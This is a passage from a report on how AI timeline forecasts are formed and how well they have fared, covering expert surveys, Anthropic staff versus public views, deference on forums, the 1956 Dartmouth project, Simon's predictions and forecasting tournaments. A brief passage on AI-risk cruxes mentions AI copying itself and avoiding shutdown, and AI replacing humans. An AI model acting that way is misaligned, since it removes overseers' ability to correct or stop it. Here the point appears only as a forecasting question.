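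The difference may have causes other than bias. Researchers expected AI to do most of the tasks within ten years, so those dates could not move forward as much as one 37 years away. ChatGPT may also have changed their view of how general a single system could be without changing when they expected a robot to fold laundry. Still, the 13-year change came in a year when the profession was talking about AI's future, so it could reflect shared mood as well as evidence. The surveys cannot separate the two because they compare two samples of recent authors rather than the same people before and after.

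### How much the wording matters

The gap between forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations, described at the start of the report, has appeared in every wave.

| Survey | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These differences are several times larger than the gap of about two decades on which AI Impacts based its case. In 2023, whether respondents were asked for a year or a probability moved the forecast for every task by 17 years, more than the combined forecast had changed since 2022. Wording alone does not explain that change, because even the 2023 respondents who received the version that produces later dates put the milestone 34 years away, compared with 37 for both versions combined in 2022.

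It is risky to attribute differences between groups' published forecasts to selection. AI Impacts compared public statements in which people had mostly chosen their own wording and milestones. An AGI researcher who says "human-level AI by 2035" and a roboticist who says "not before 2060" may have different machines in mind. Müller and Bostrom's comparison is smaller but more informative, because they gave the most-cited authors and the people at the AGI conferences the same definition.

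Experts can disagree widely even when they are asked the same question. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. Someone who talked only to experts in one of these groups would hear a consensus that the other group does not share.

### Staff of an AI company and the public

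The widest recent gap between insiders and outsiders appears in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that put largely the same questions to staff at the AI company Anthropic and to US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Both figures would have been surprising at AGI-09, where the 50% date for Nobel-quality research was 2045.

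According to a Korean-language summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the 10,980 US adults belonged to an opt-in online panel, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the population. The 1,334 staff answered an internal poll in August 2026, and the researchers did not weight their answers. The public could choose "don't know", which between 12% and 21% did depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out. Staff had no such option but could skip questions.

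This difference in format cannot explain much of the gap. If between 12% and 21% of the public chose "don't know" on the Nobel question, counting them as not expecting a discovery by 2030 would lower the public's figure from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Dropping the "don't know" answers therefore made the two groups look slightly more alike. Opinion also moved quickly, and a repeat of the public survey in September put the figure at 44%.

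Selection could explain the whole gap if it were strong enough, and believing that AI will soon make great discoveries is a fairly obvious reason to join a company that builds it. By the formula used earlier for the filtered room, people who expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would have to be about 16 times as likely as other US adults to end up among the staff who responded. But most adults would never apply to an AI company or have the skills to be hired. If 70% of the people who could realistically get such a job already held this view (an invented figure), a factor of a little over four would be enough.

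Knowledge could also explain the gap. Anthropic's staff use advanced AI every day, and some of them see models before the public does. 59% of staff said AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who use AI at work. Sacher and colleagues think the two groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of how it affects the economy. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

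But the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do and differed over how fast it would improve, which is harder to learn from daily use. A staff member may have seen from the inside how several generations of models improved, which is evidence about the trend. But they have also spent months or years among colleagues who expect the trend to continue, and may own shares whose value depends on it.

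Selection, knowledge, immersion and financial interest would each lead staff to expect faster progress than the public does, so comparing the two groups cannot show which is responsible. If new employees already answered like their colleagues on their first day, selection would be the likely cause. If their forecasts moved earlier over the first year, the likely cause would be knowledge or immersion. To help separate those two, the company could compare staff who work with unreleased models with staff who share the same offices but do not. Surveying former employees who have sold their shares would help isolate the effect of financial interest.

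When asked about their own jobs, most of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work, while only one US worker in twenty thought the same. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the jobs, because AI is much better at writing software than at caring for patients or repairing roofs. The Nobel question does not have this problem because everyone was judging the same achievement.

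### Whom forecasters follow

Even a survey without selection effects could overstate how much a group knows if its members got their forecasts from the same people. Researchers use the term "deference" for adopting a forecast because someone else holds it. An "independent impression" is the forecast a person would give from their own reasoning, before adjusting for what others think.

*Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk at length, were asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. The two most common answers were the respondents themselves, meaning their independent impressions, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on when transformative AI might arrive. Each came up at least twice as often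 as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky were the next most common answers.

The worry behind such a survey is that a whole community's views may come from about ten people. By the formula for effective sample size, ten people whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3 provide as much information as about 2.7 independent opinions. If everyone else copied them, thousands of forum users would provide no more information than those ten.

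The correlation among the leading names' views is unlikely to be low. The survey's organisers thought that some of these people relied on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster with Cotra's report, and Yudkowsky in another with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Grouped this way, the five most-named people other than the respondents themselves count as three sources.

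Many respondents reported independent impressions, which is somewhat reassuring, though perhaps less than it seems. One reader suggested that people with their own views had more reason to respond, because the community admires independent thinking. Another thought that some respondents would rather not admit, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own. It is also unclear how much work a forecast requires before it counts as independent. Someone who read Cotra's report, changed two of its assumptions and got a date five years earlier could reasonably call the result either deference or an independent impression.

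Deference can be sensible for an individual. Cotra had spent far longer on the question than most forum users could, and a user who copied her forecast may well have been more accurate than one who spent a weekend building their own. But anyone who later counts the copies as separate opinions will overestimate how many people reached that forecast independently. The survey's organisers warned that their 91 volunteers were probably not representative even of forum users, and they did not measure how much weight each person gave to the names on their list, so the number of independent sources behind the community's forecasts remains unknown.

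The people who run expert surveys and the people who answer them also overlap. Sandberg co-ran the 2011 conference survey and helped word Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. In 2025 he answered *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of expert forecasts about computer systems that could have experiences of their own. The philosophers David Chalmers and Patrick Butlin commented on that project and took part in it as experts. Rose Hadshar, another participant, had given feedback on the deference survey.

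Overlap is natural in a small field and is not evidence that any of these people gave a bad forecast, but a reader who finds several expert surveys in agreement should check how many people took part in more than one. Respondents may also misjudge how much they agree. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far they differed from the typical researcher on when machines would outperform people at every task, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot", even though individual forecasts varied widely.

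## Predictions made at founding meetings and what became of them

Most of the dates given in surveys are still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. Many forecasts from the first decades of AI research have come due, and some of the best known were far too early. People often cite these misses as proof that enthusiasts get carried away when they gather. This conclusion holds only if the pioneers actually made the forecasts attributed to them and if meeting one another made them more optimistic.

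### The Dartmouth summer project

Historians usually date the start of AI research to a summer project at Dartmouth College in 1956. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) outlined a two-month study by ten men, based on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. They hoped to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They predicted that a well-chosen group working together for a summer could make "a significant advance" toward at least one of these goals.

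The proposal gives no date for human-level AI, and an advance on one of several problems is a fairly modest target, but some later accounts describe the proposal as a promise to build a thinking machine by September. The organisers wrote the conjecture the year before the meeting, so it is not evidence of what the attendees came to believe there. A page of AAAI, a professional society for AI researchers, instead describes it as a slogan that the attendees adopted.

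John McCarthy, the mathematician whose idea the project was, recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that he had in mind scientists already interested in intelligent machines, such as Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and John von Neumann. The Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 he wanted, and by the time the money came through, most people had made plans for the summer. Some invitees never came, and nearly all the others came for short periods that did not all overlap. The group did no real joint work and produced no report.

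The forecast was therefore never properly tested, because it was about what a group could do together in a summer. Some advances did follow. McCarthy took the idea of list processing from Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, and it led him to the programming language Lisp, which he began in 1958. By 1959, a colleague of another organiser had used a suggestion of Minsky's to write a program that proved geometry theorems. But Newell, Simon and Shaw had a working program that proved theorems in logic before the meeting.

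The organisers were more clearly wrong about computers. They accepted that the machines of 1955 might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of those machines. Progress since then has depended heavily on faster machines.

### Simon's four predictions

Simon and Newell wrote a talk that made four predictions for the next ten years. Simon delivered it on 14 November 1957 at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

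| Prediction for November 1967 | What happened | How late |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, though not for an official title | About 30 years |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | A program solved the Robbins problem, a question in algebra from the 1930s, in 1996 | About 29 years, on a loose reading |
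| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | No agreed date, because the prediction does not specify which critics or how many | Unclear |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or statements about the characteristics of programs | Computer models became influential, but most theories do not take this form | Not met |

*1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) gives the chess date, and *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997) reports the Robbins result. Sullivan pointed out that the program proved the theorem but did not discover it, since a mathematician had posed the problem. OpenAI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 fits the prediction better, because nobody knew beforehand what the answer would be. If that solution counts, the prediction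 came true about 59 years late.

Simon had little evidence for such short dates, and he warned his audience that successful programs of this sort were "still very few". One played a fair game of checkers, and several others could play rudimentary chess. He had better evidence for the music prediction, since a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing and a competent judge had told him that the results were aesthetically interesting.

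In a 1998 email exchange titled *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Simon told the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport that he considered the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons. That is too generous, since the chess milestone took about four times as long as he had said. But he was right that computers would eventually do what he predicted, which many people doubted at the time.

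### Famous forecasts in their original context

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces many early predictions to their original sources. It concludes that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how strong it was.

The most extreme forecast in circulation comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, in which Minsky supposedly predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article's author also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald", so there is good reason to believe Minsky.

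Simon is also often quoted for his 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This defence is only partly convincing, because people can have a comparative advantage at a job even if machines do it better, as long as the machines' lead is larger in other jobs. Simon's sentence still looks like a claim about what machines would be able to do, and that claim was wrong.

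Some forecasts remain clearly too early after such checks. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1962 he predicted that machines would drive an explosive advance in science in 1978, and in 1970 he predicted a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. His dates were 20, 16 and 24 years away when he gave them.

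### Caution in the 1970s and 1980s

Not everyone who worked on AI was this optimistic. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human to be built within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that.

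The median answer was about 50 years, or 2022. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts noted that almost all later surveys had shorter medians, mostly 30 to 40 years. If the milestone arrives in 2034, the date the conference-goer started with, the median answer will have been 12 years too early for an event 62 years away. The 27% who said 20 years or less were much further off.

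Historians know little about how the poll was done. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie even ran it himself. One later paper describes the respondents as the audience of a lecture series in London, but Michie mentions those lectures only as the origin of his article. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so he could only record samples of opinion.

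Insiders who met in this period did not always predict that AI would arrive soon. In June 1972, ten researchers, including Michie and McCarthy, met at Lake Como to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence, but participants said it was "too early" to speculate about them. Powell (2023) argues that this was disingenuous, since the same people were actively predicting risks, and that it let them put off addressing those risks. If so, the group had a motive to sound cautious.

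The best-known pessimist of the period, the applied mathematician James Lighthill, came from outside the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey of AI and replies from several researchers. Lighthill thought work on building intelligent machines was justified only where it connected practical automation with the study of the brain. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government relied on his survey when it ended support for AI research in all but two universities.

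Lighthill's pessimism about the methods of 1973 holds up fairly well. Muehlhauser's sources agree that by the middle of the decade, most AI researchers had also begun to see how hard human-level AI would be. But his pessimism about whether general machine intelligence was worth pursuing has aged badly. He was assessing the value of research, not forecasting a date, so it is hard to say by how many years he was wrong. An assessment like his can also delay the progress he doubted, by leading funders to stop paying for the research.

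The disappointment made researchers reluctant to name dates. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. When AI funding surged again in the early 1980s, most of it went to "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Insiders also gathered for a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of that boom, where senior researchers warned their colleagues that expectations were too high and that an "AI winter" could follow.

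### The fiftieth anniversary

In July 2006, five of the participants in the 1956 Dartmouth conference returned for AI@50. Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, recorded what they expected by 2056. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not assured. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would not reach it by then. Trenchard More thought it very unlikely that machines would ever match human imagination, whereas Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off. Any common view of AI's future they may have formed in 1956 had not lasted.

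The inventor Ray Kurzweil told the same conference that AI would be able to pass the Turing test within 25 years, and many attendees disagreed. Language models have since passed some versions of the test, well within his deadline. In the audience poll mentioned earlier, 82% of answers were either "more than 50 years" or "never", which looks too pessimistic beside the forecasts that experts and superforecasters gave in 2026.

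But that poll is a poor guide to expert opinion. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports Muehlhauser's suggestion that many of the voters were probably students, and Moor mentions that several dozen graduate students and postdocs attended. The question also asked about simulating "every aspect of human intelligence", which some people may have taken to include consciousness, so they could have answered "never" and still expected a computer to do their job.

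### Are predictions always 20 years away?

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tried to look beyond famous examples by analysing a database of 257 predictions about AI, made from the 1950s onwards. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI, and the researchers converted each into a single median year. The most common predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away. The researchers also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

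The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the database had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than, for example, a model or an argument. Five people, including Kurzweil and Good, appeared in both groups because they had given reasons only some of the time. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

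| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, and four times as likely as people outside these fields. But the samples are tiny. In the edited version of the database, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, only 41 people with predictions from 2000 or later gave a year by which they thought AI was more likely than not, and only six of them were in the "other" group.

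The clustering has held up better than the comparison with non-experts, but it is weak evidence for the joke that AI is always 20 years away. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 were similarly far ahead, which is unsurprising because most of them were made within twenty years of one another. All six predictions from before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, and 30 years was the median for the whole collection. There would be a 1.6% chance of all six falling below the median if early predictors were no more optimistic than later ones.

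Repeating the same number of years is not necessarily irrational either. Someone who thinks human-level AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always have a median about 20 years away. On that view, starting in 1956, there was a 14% chance that it would still not have arrived by 2012. Its absence was about 7 times as likely under a forecast that had ruled it out before 2012, so it was evidence that 3.4% was too high. That should have moved forecasters towards later dates, but it did not prove that every forecast of 20 years was foolish.

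Many of the people in the database had also influenced one another. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions in the edited version came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The futurists, who talked on the same mailing lists or corresponded with people who did, made 18 of the predictions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, those 18 would provide about as much information as three independent predictions. The organisation that commissioned the database was close to this group, so its researchers may have found these predictions more easily than others.

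### Which predictions survive

Historians can count only the predictions that somebody wrote down. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why these are likely to give early dates for AI. People who expect AI soon have something surprising to announce and more reason to worry, and publishers prefer alarming books to reassuring ones. Researchers can also introduce the bias. Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original database listed Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

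AI Impacts illustrates a subtler version with ten imaginary authors who each write a book about the year 2050. Each expects AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the other five have no reason to. A reader who collected dates from the books would get an average of about 2025, but the average for all ten authors is about 2050.

In practice, the effect seems smaller. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and estimated that the median public prediction was early by less than a decade, though the comparison is rough and the gap varied between surveys. A bias of that size could make Simon's colleagues seem to have agreed with him more than they did, but it could not explain his own 30-year error about chess, which he made in print regardless of what they thought.

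Grace counted 63 answers in Michie's 1972 poll, compared with only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the database. Of the poll's respondents, 17 expected human-level AI within 20 years. Even if all 11 other predictions agreed with them, the total would be 28 out of 74, or 38%. A reader who knew only the famous predictions would think that nearly everyone expected it soon. But the poll took place 16 years after the Dartmouth project, after some early hopes had been disappointed, so opinion in 1956 could have been more optimistic.

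Nobody polled AI researchers in 1956, or scientists who had turned down an invitation to Dartmouth. Most early AI papers contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might arrive, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less motivation to write about it. Some records of scepticism survive. One of Simon's later colleagues, quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, remembered laughing at the chess prediction because he knew too much about chess. Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe heavy criticism of the 1957 speech from psychologists and mathematicians. One mathematician, Richard Bellman, advised would-be prophets to "Never make negative predictions" in a sardonic 1958 reply, *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*.

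People are also more likely to quote a prediction that failed. Suppose half of the 1950s predictions that gave a date failed, and people today are five times as likely to quote a failed one. Five-sixths of the quotations would then be of failed predictions. Minsky's supposed forecast in *Life* spread widely even though he denied making it, while few people quote the computer scientists who told Michie that human-level AI would take more than 50 years.

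### Did the meetings cause the optimism?

The Dartmouth project seems to have gathered people who were already optimistic. Alan Turing had predicted in 1950 that computers would pass his test 30% of the time by 2000. By McCarthy's account, Newell and Simon had begun continuous work on AI in 1954. The proposal's most optimistic sentences date from 1955, before the meeting took place. I. J. Good gave some of the earliest dates on record, and he is not among the people McCarthy remembered having in mind for the project.

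McCarthy also recalled that people who already worked on AI mostly continued with their own approaches that summer, and that those who mainly worked on other problems did not take up AI. If the meeting had strongly influenced its guests, some of them should have changed approach or started working on AI. This is one organiser's memory after three decades, and McCarthy said that a historian ought to check the documents. He gave much the same account at the 2006 anniversary, but that adds little because it relies on the same person's memory.

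Shannon is the most useful individual case. He helped write the proposal and took part in the project, yet he stayed cautious, and his views before and after the meeting look much the same. Shortly before the project, while editing a collection of papers with McCarthy, he rejected any title that hinted at machine intelligence because he thought it would seem arrogant. In 1961 he told a panel that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a completely different type of computer. Two years later he expected remarkable advances from some existing methods within ten or twenty years, but little that was spectacular from simulated neural networks.

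Simon's predictions are even harder to blame on a meeting. He made them at a banquet for a society of operations researchers, not AI enthusiasts, and he based them on existing programs, including one he had written with Newell and Shaw. Pride in his own work may have biased him.

The same uncertainty affects newer conference data. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. Those at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than those at two general ones, even after the researchers controlled for job, region and gender. As with the Oxford AGI conferences, nobody had asked attendees for dates beforehand.

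Social influence may have been stronger in the laboratories, where researchers spent years together. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, the young AI scientists of the 1950s and 1960s believed that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Deep Blue later beat the world's best player without being able to do much else. When Minsky predicted in 1961 that machines might surpass people within his lifetime, he added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. If they agreed partly because they shared the assumption about chess, their agreement should have added little to anyone's confidence in the prediction.

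Outside criticism could have exposed that assumption. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote a long critique of AI's methods. Muehlhauser considers it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded, and when they did, they often misrepresented his arguments. Muehlhauser admits he might have ignored Dreyfus too, since a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger would not have seemed a promising critic of computer science.

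## Forecasting tournaments and the underestimation of AI progress

Herbert Simon did not attach probabilities to his predictions, and nobody collected the forecasts of colleagues who disagreed with him. Organisers of forecasting tournaments avoid both problems by choosing the questions in advance, asking all participants for probabilities, and scoring every forecast once the answers are known. Some organisers have also tested whether discussion makes forecasters more accurate, and several recent tournaments have included questions about AI.

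### Teams and training in the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project ran experiments on its own forecasters during the tournament it won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when volunteers forecast 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to work alone, to work alone but with access to the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25, where they could share news, explain their forecasts and criticise one another's.

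Within each arrangement, some people had about 45 minutes of training in probability. It taught them to check how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence. Others had training in imagining scenarios, or no training.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not. Someone who says 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

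| First-year forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Saw others' forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Saw others' forecasts, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

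In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered the score by 10%, working in a team by about 18%, and the two together by 25%. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives rounder figures for the whole project, about 10% for training and about 10% for working in a team or a prediction market. Because forecasters were randomly assigned to teams, a preference for teamwork cannot explain the advantage. Nobody has made a similar randomized comparison for AI conferences, whose attendees differ from other people before they arrive.

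In the first year, untrained teams started barely ahead of untrained individuals, and their lead grew as each event approached, as one would expect if members were sharing news. But in the second year, the untrained teams were ahead from the first week.

The like-minded groups described earlier often became more extreme when they talked, but these teams became more accurate. One reason is that the researchers had formed the teams at random, so they were not like-minded. The researchers also tried to limit conformity. They taught members to ask for evidence and criticise constructively, and the website did not systematically display teammates' forecasts. According to Medical Xpress (2015), members could discuss their reasons and still submit forecasts anonymously, which Barbara Mellers, one of the lead researchers, called a type of teamwork that "protects dissent".

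Feedback probably helped too. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so a team whose members had talked each other into a bold forecast would soon see how much it had hurt their score. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that people make more careful claims when they expect to learn soon whether they were right.

The experiment cannot show which of these features mattered, because the teams had all of them at once. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) credits the combination of sharing articles and arguing about evidence under self-critical norms. The experiment measured accuracy rather than polarisation. Teams did better partly because their forecasts distinguished more sharply between events that happened and events that did not. Discussion may well have made their forecasts more extreme in that sense, but usually in the right direction.

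Good habits did not help with every surprise. One question asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the usual rate for such events, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question and untrained individuals 1.31, roughly equivalent to steady forecasts of 15% and 19%.

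Tetlock and colleagues report that forecasters in the tournament both overreacted and underreacted to news, and that underreaction did more harm. This and Augenblick and Rabin's finding that tournament forecasters' beliefs moved too much can both be true, because a person can shift back and forth from week to week and still be slow to abandon a wrong starting point. In forecasts about AI, being slow to update did more harm than moving too much.

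### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were about half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They debated 59 questions, some about the next two years and others about 2100.

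*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions online in separate groups. In the third stage, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and revised their forecasts again. Finally, teams read summaries of other teams' arguments and made their last changes.

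The organisers could not wait until after 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about that year, so they offered bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Rewarding accurate predictions of others' forecasts is risky because a participant with good but unusual reasons earns nothing extra for them, though it does give participants a motive to understand those who disagree with them.

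At the end of the tournament, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts put the chance that it would cause extinction at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion.

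The forecasts may be sensitive to how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public to give the risk of extinction as odds rather than as a percentage, their estimates were nearly a million times lower. One of its employees expected a weaker effect among superforecasters and experts, but the institute had not tested this.

Four months of paid argument thus changed these participants' views less than three days changed the conference-goer's. Several participants blamed the format when they discussed the results online. They had argued in comment threads with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, and a reply could take more than a week. One thought that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. The experts also dropped out at a higher rate (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters), so superforecasters came to outnumber the experts who were supposed to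 persuade them.

These explanations fit the experiments on voice and face-to-face contact, but nobody ran the same debate in person. The arguments may also have been familiar and not have justified much of an update. Either way, the result counts against the idea that any long exposure to the other side moves people towards its view. That shift may require friendship, admiration and a clear majority, all of which were mostly missing from this tournament.

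The gap may also reflect who the experts were. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the experts may have formed their views through the kind of social immersion that this tournament lacked.

### Twenty-two people and an eight-week argument

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 people who were very worried that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover. It also recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The participants read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant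 spent 31.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The two groups moved only slightly closer together. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end, so a sceptic would still have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 210 to reach the concerned group's view. Some of the movement was also unrelated to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

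Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI exceeding human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains would exist by 2100.

The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Their forecasts for a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

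These disagreements reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been disastrous for others. Neither assumption is a finding about AI, and a person could easily absorb either from colleagues.

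The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds most. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the median pair, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks people would mostly treat such a change as a sign that important news had come out. That inference is sensible if the peers assess the news independently, but it can start an information cascade if each of them is waiting to see what the others do.

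### Scoring the forecasts about AI

The first evidence that forecasters were underestimating AI progress came from a smaller contest. Sarma and colleagues describe forecasts that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition math problems. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind made the largest errors, while Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the most accurate. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

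The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on the 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probability each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
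|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

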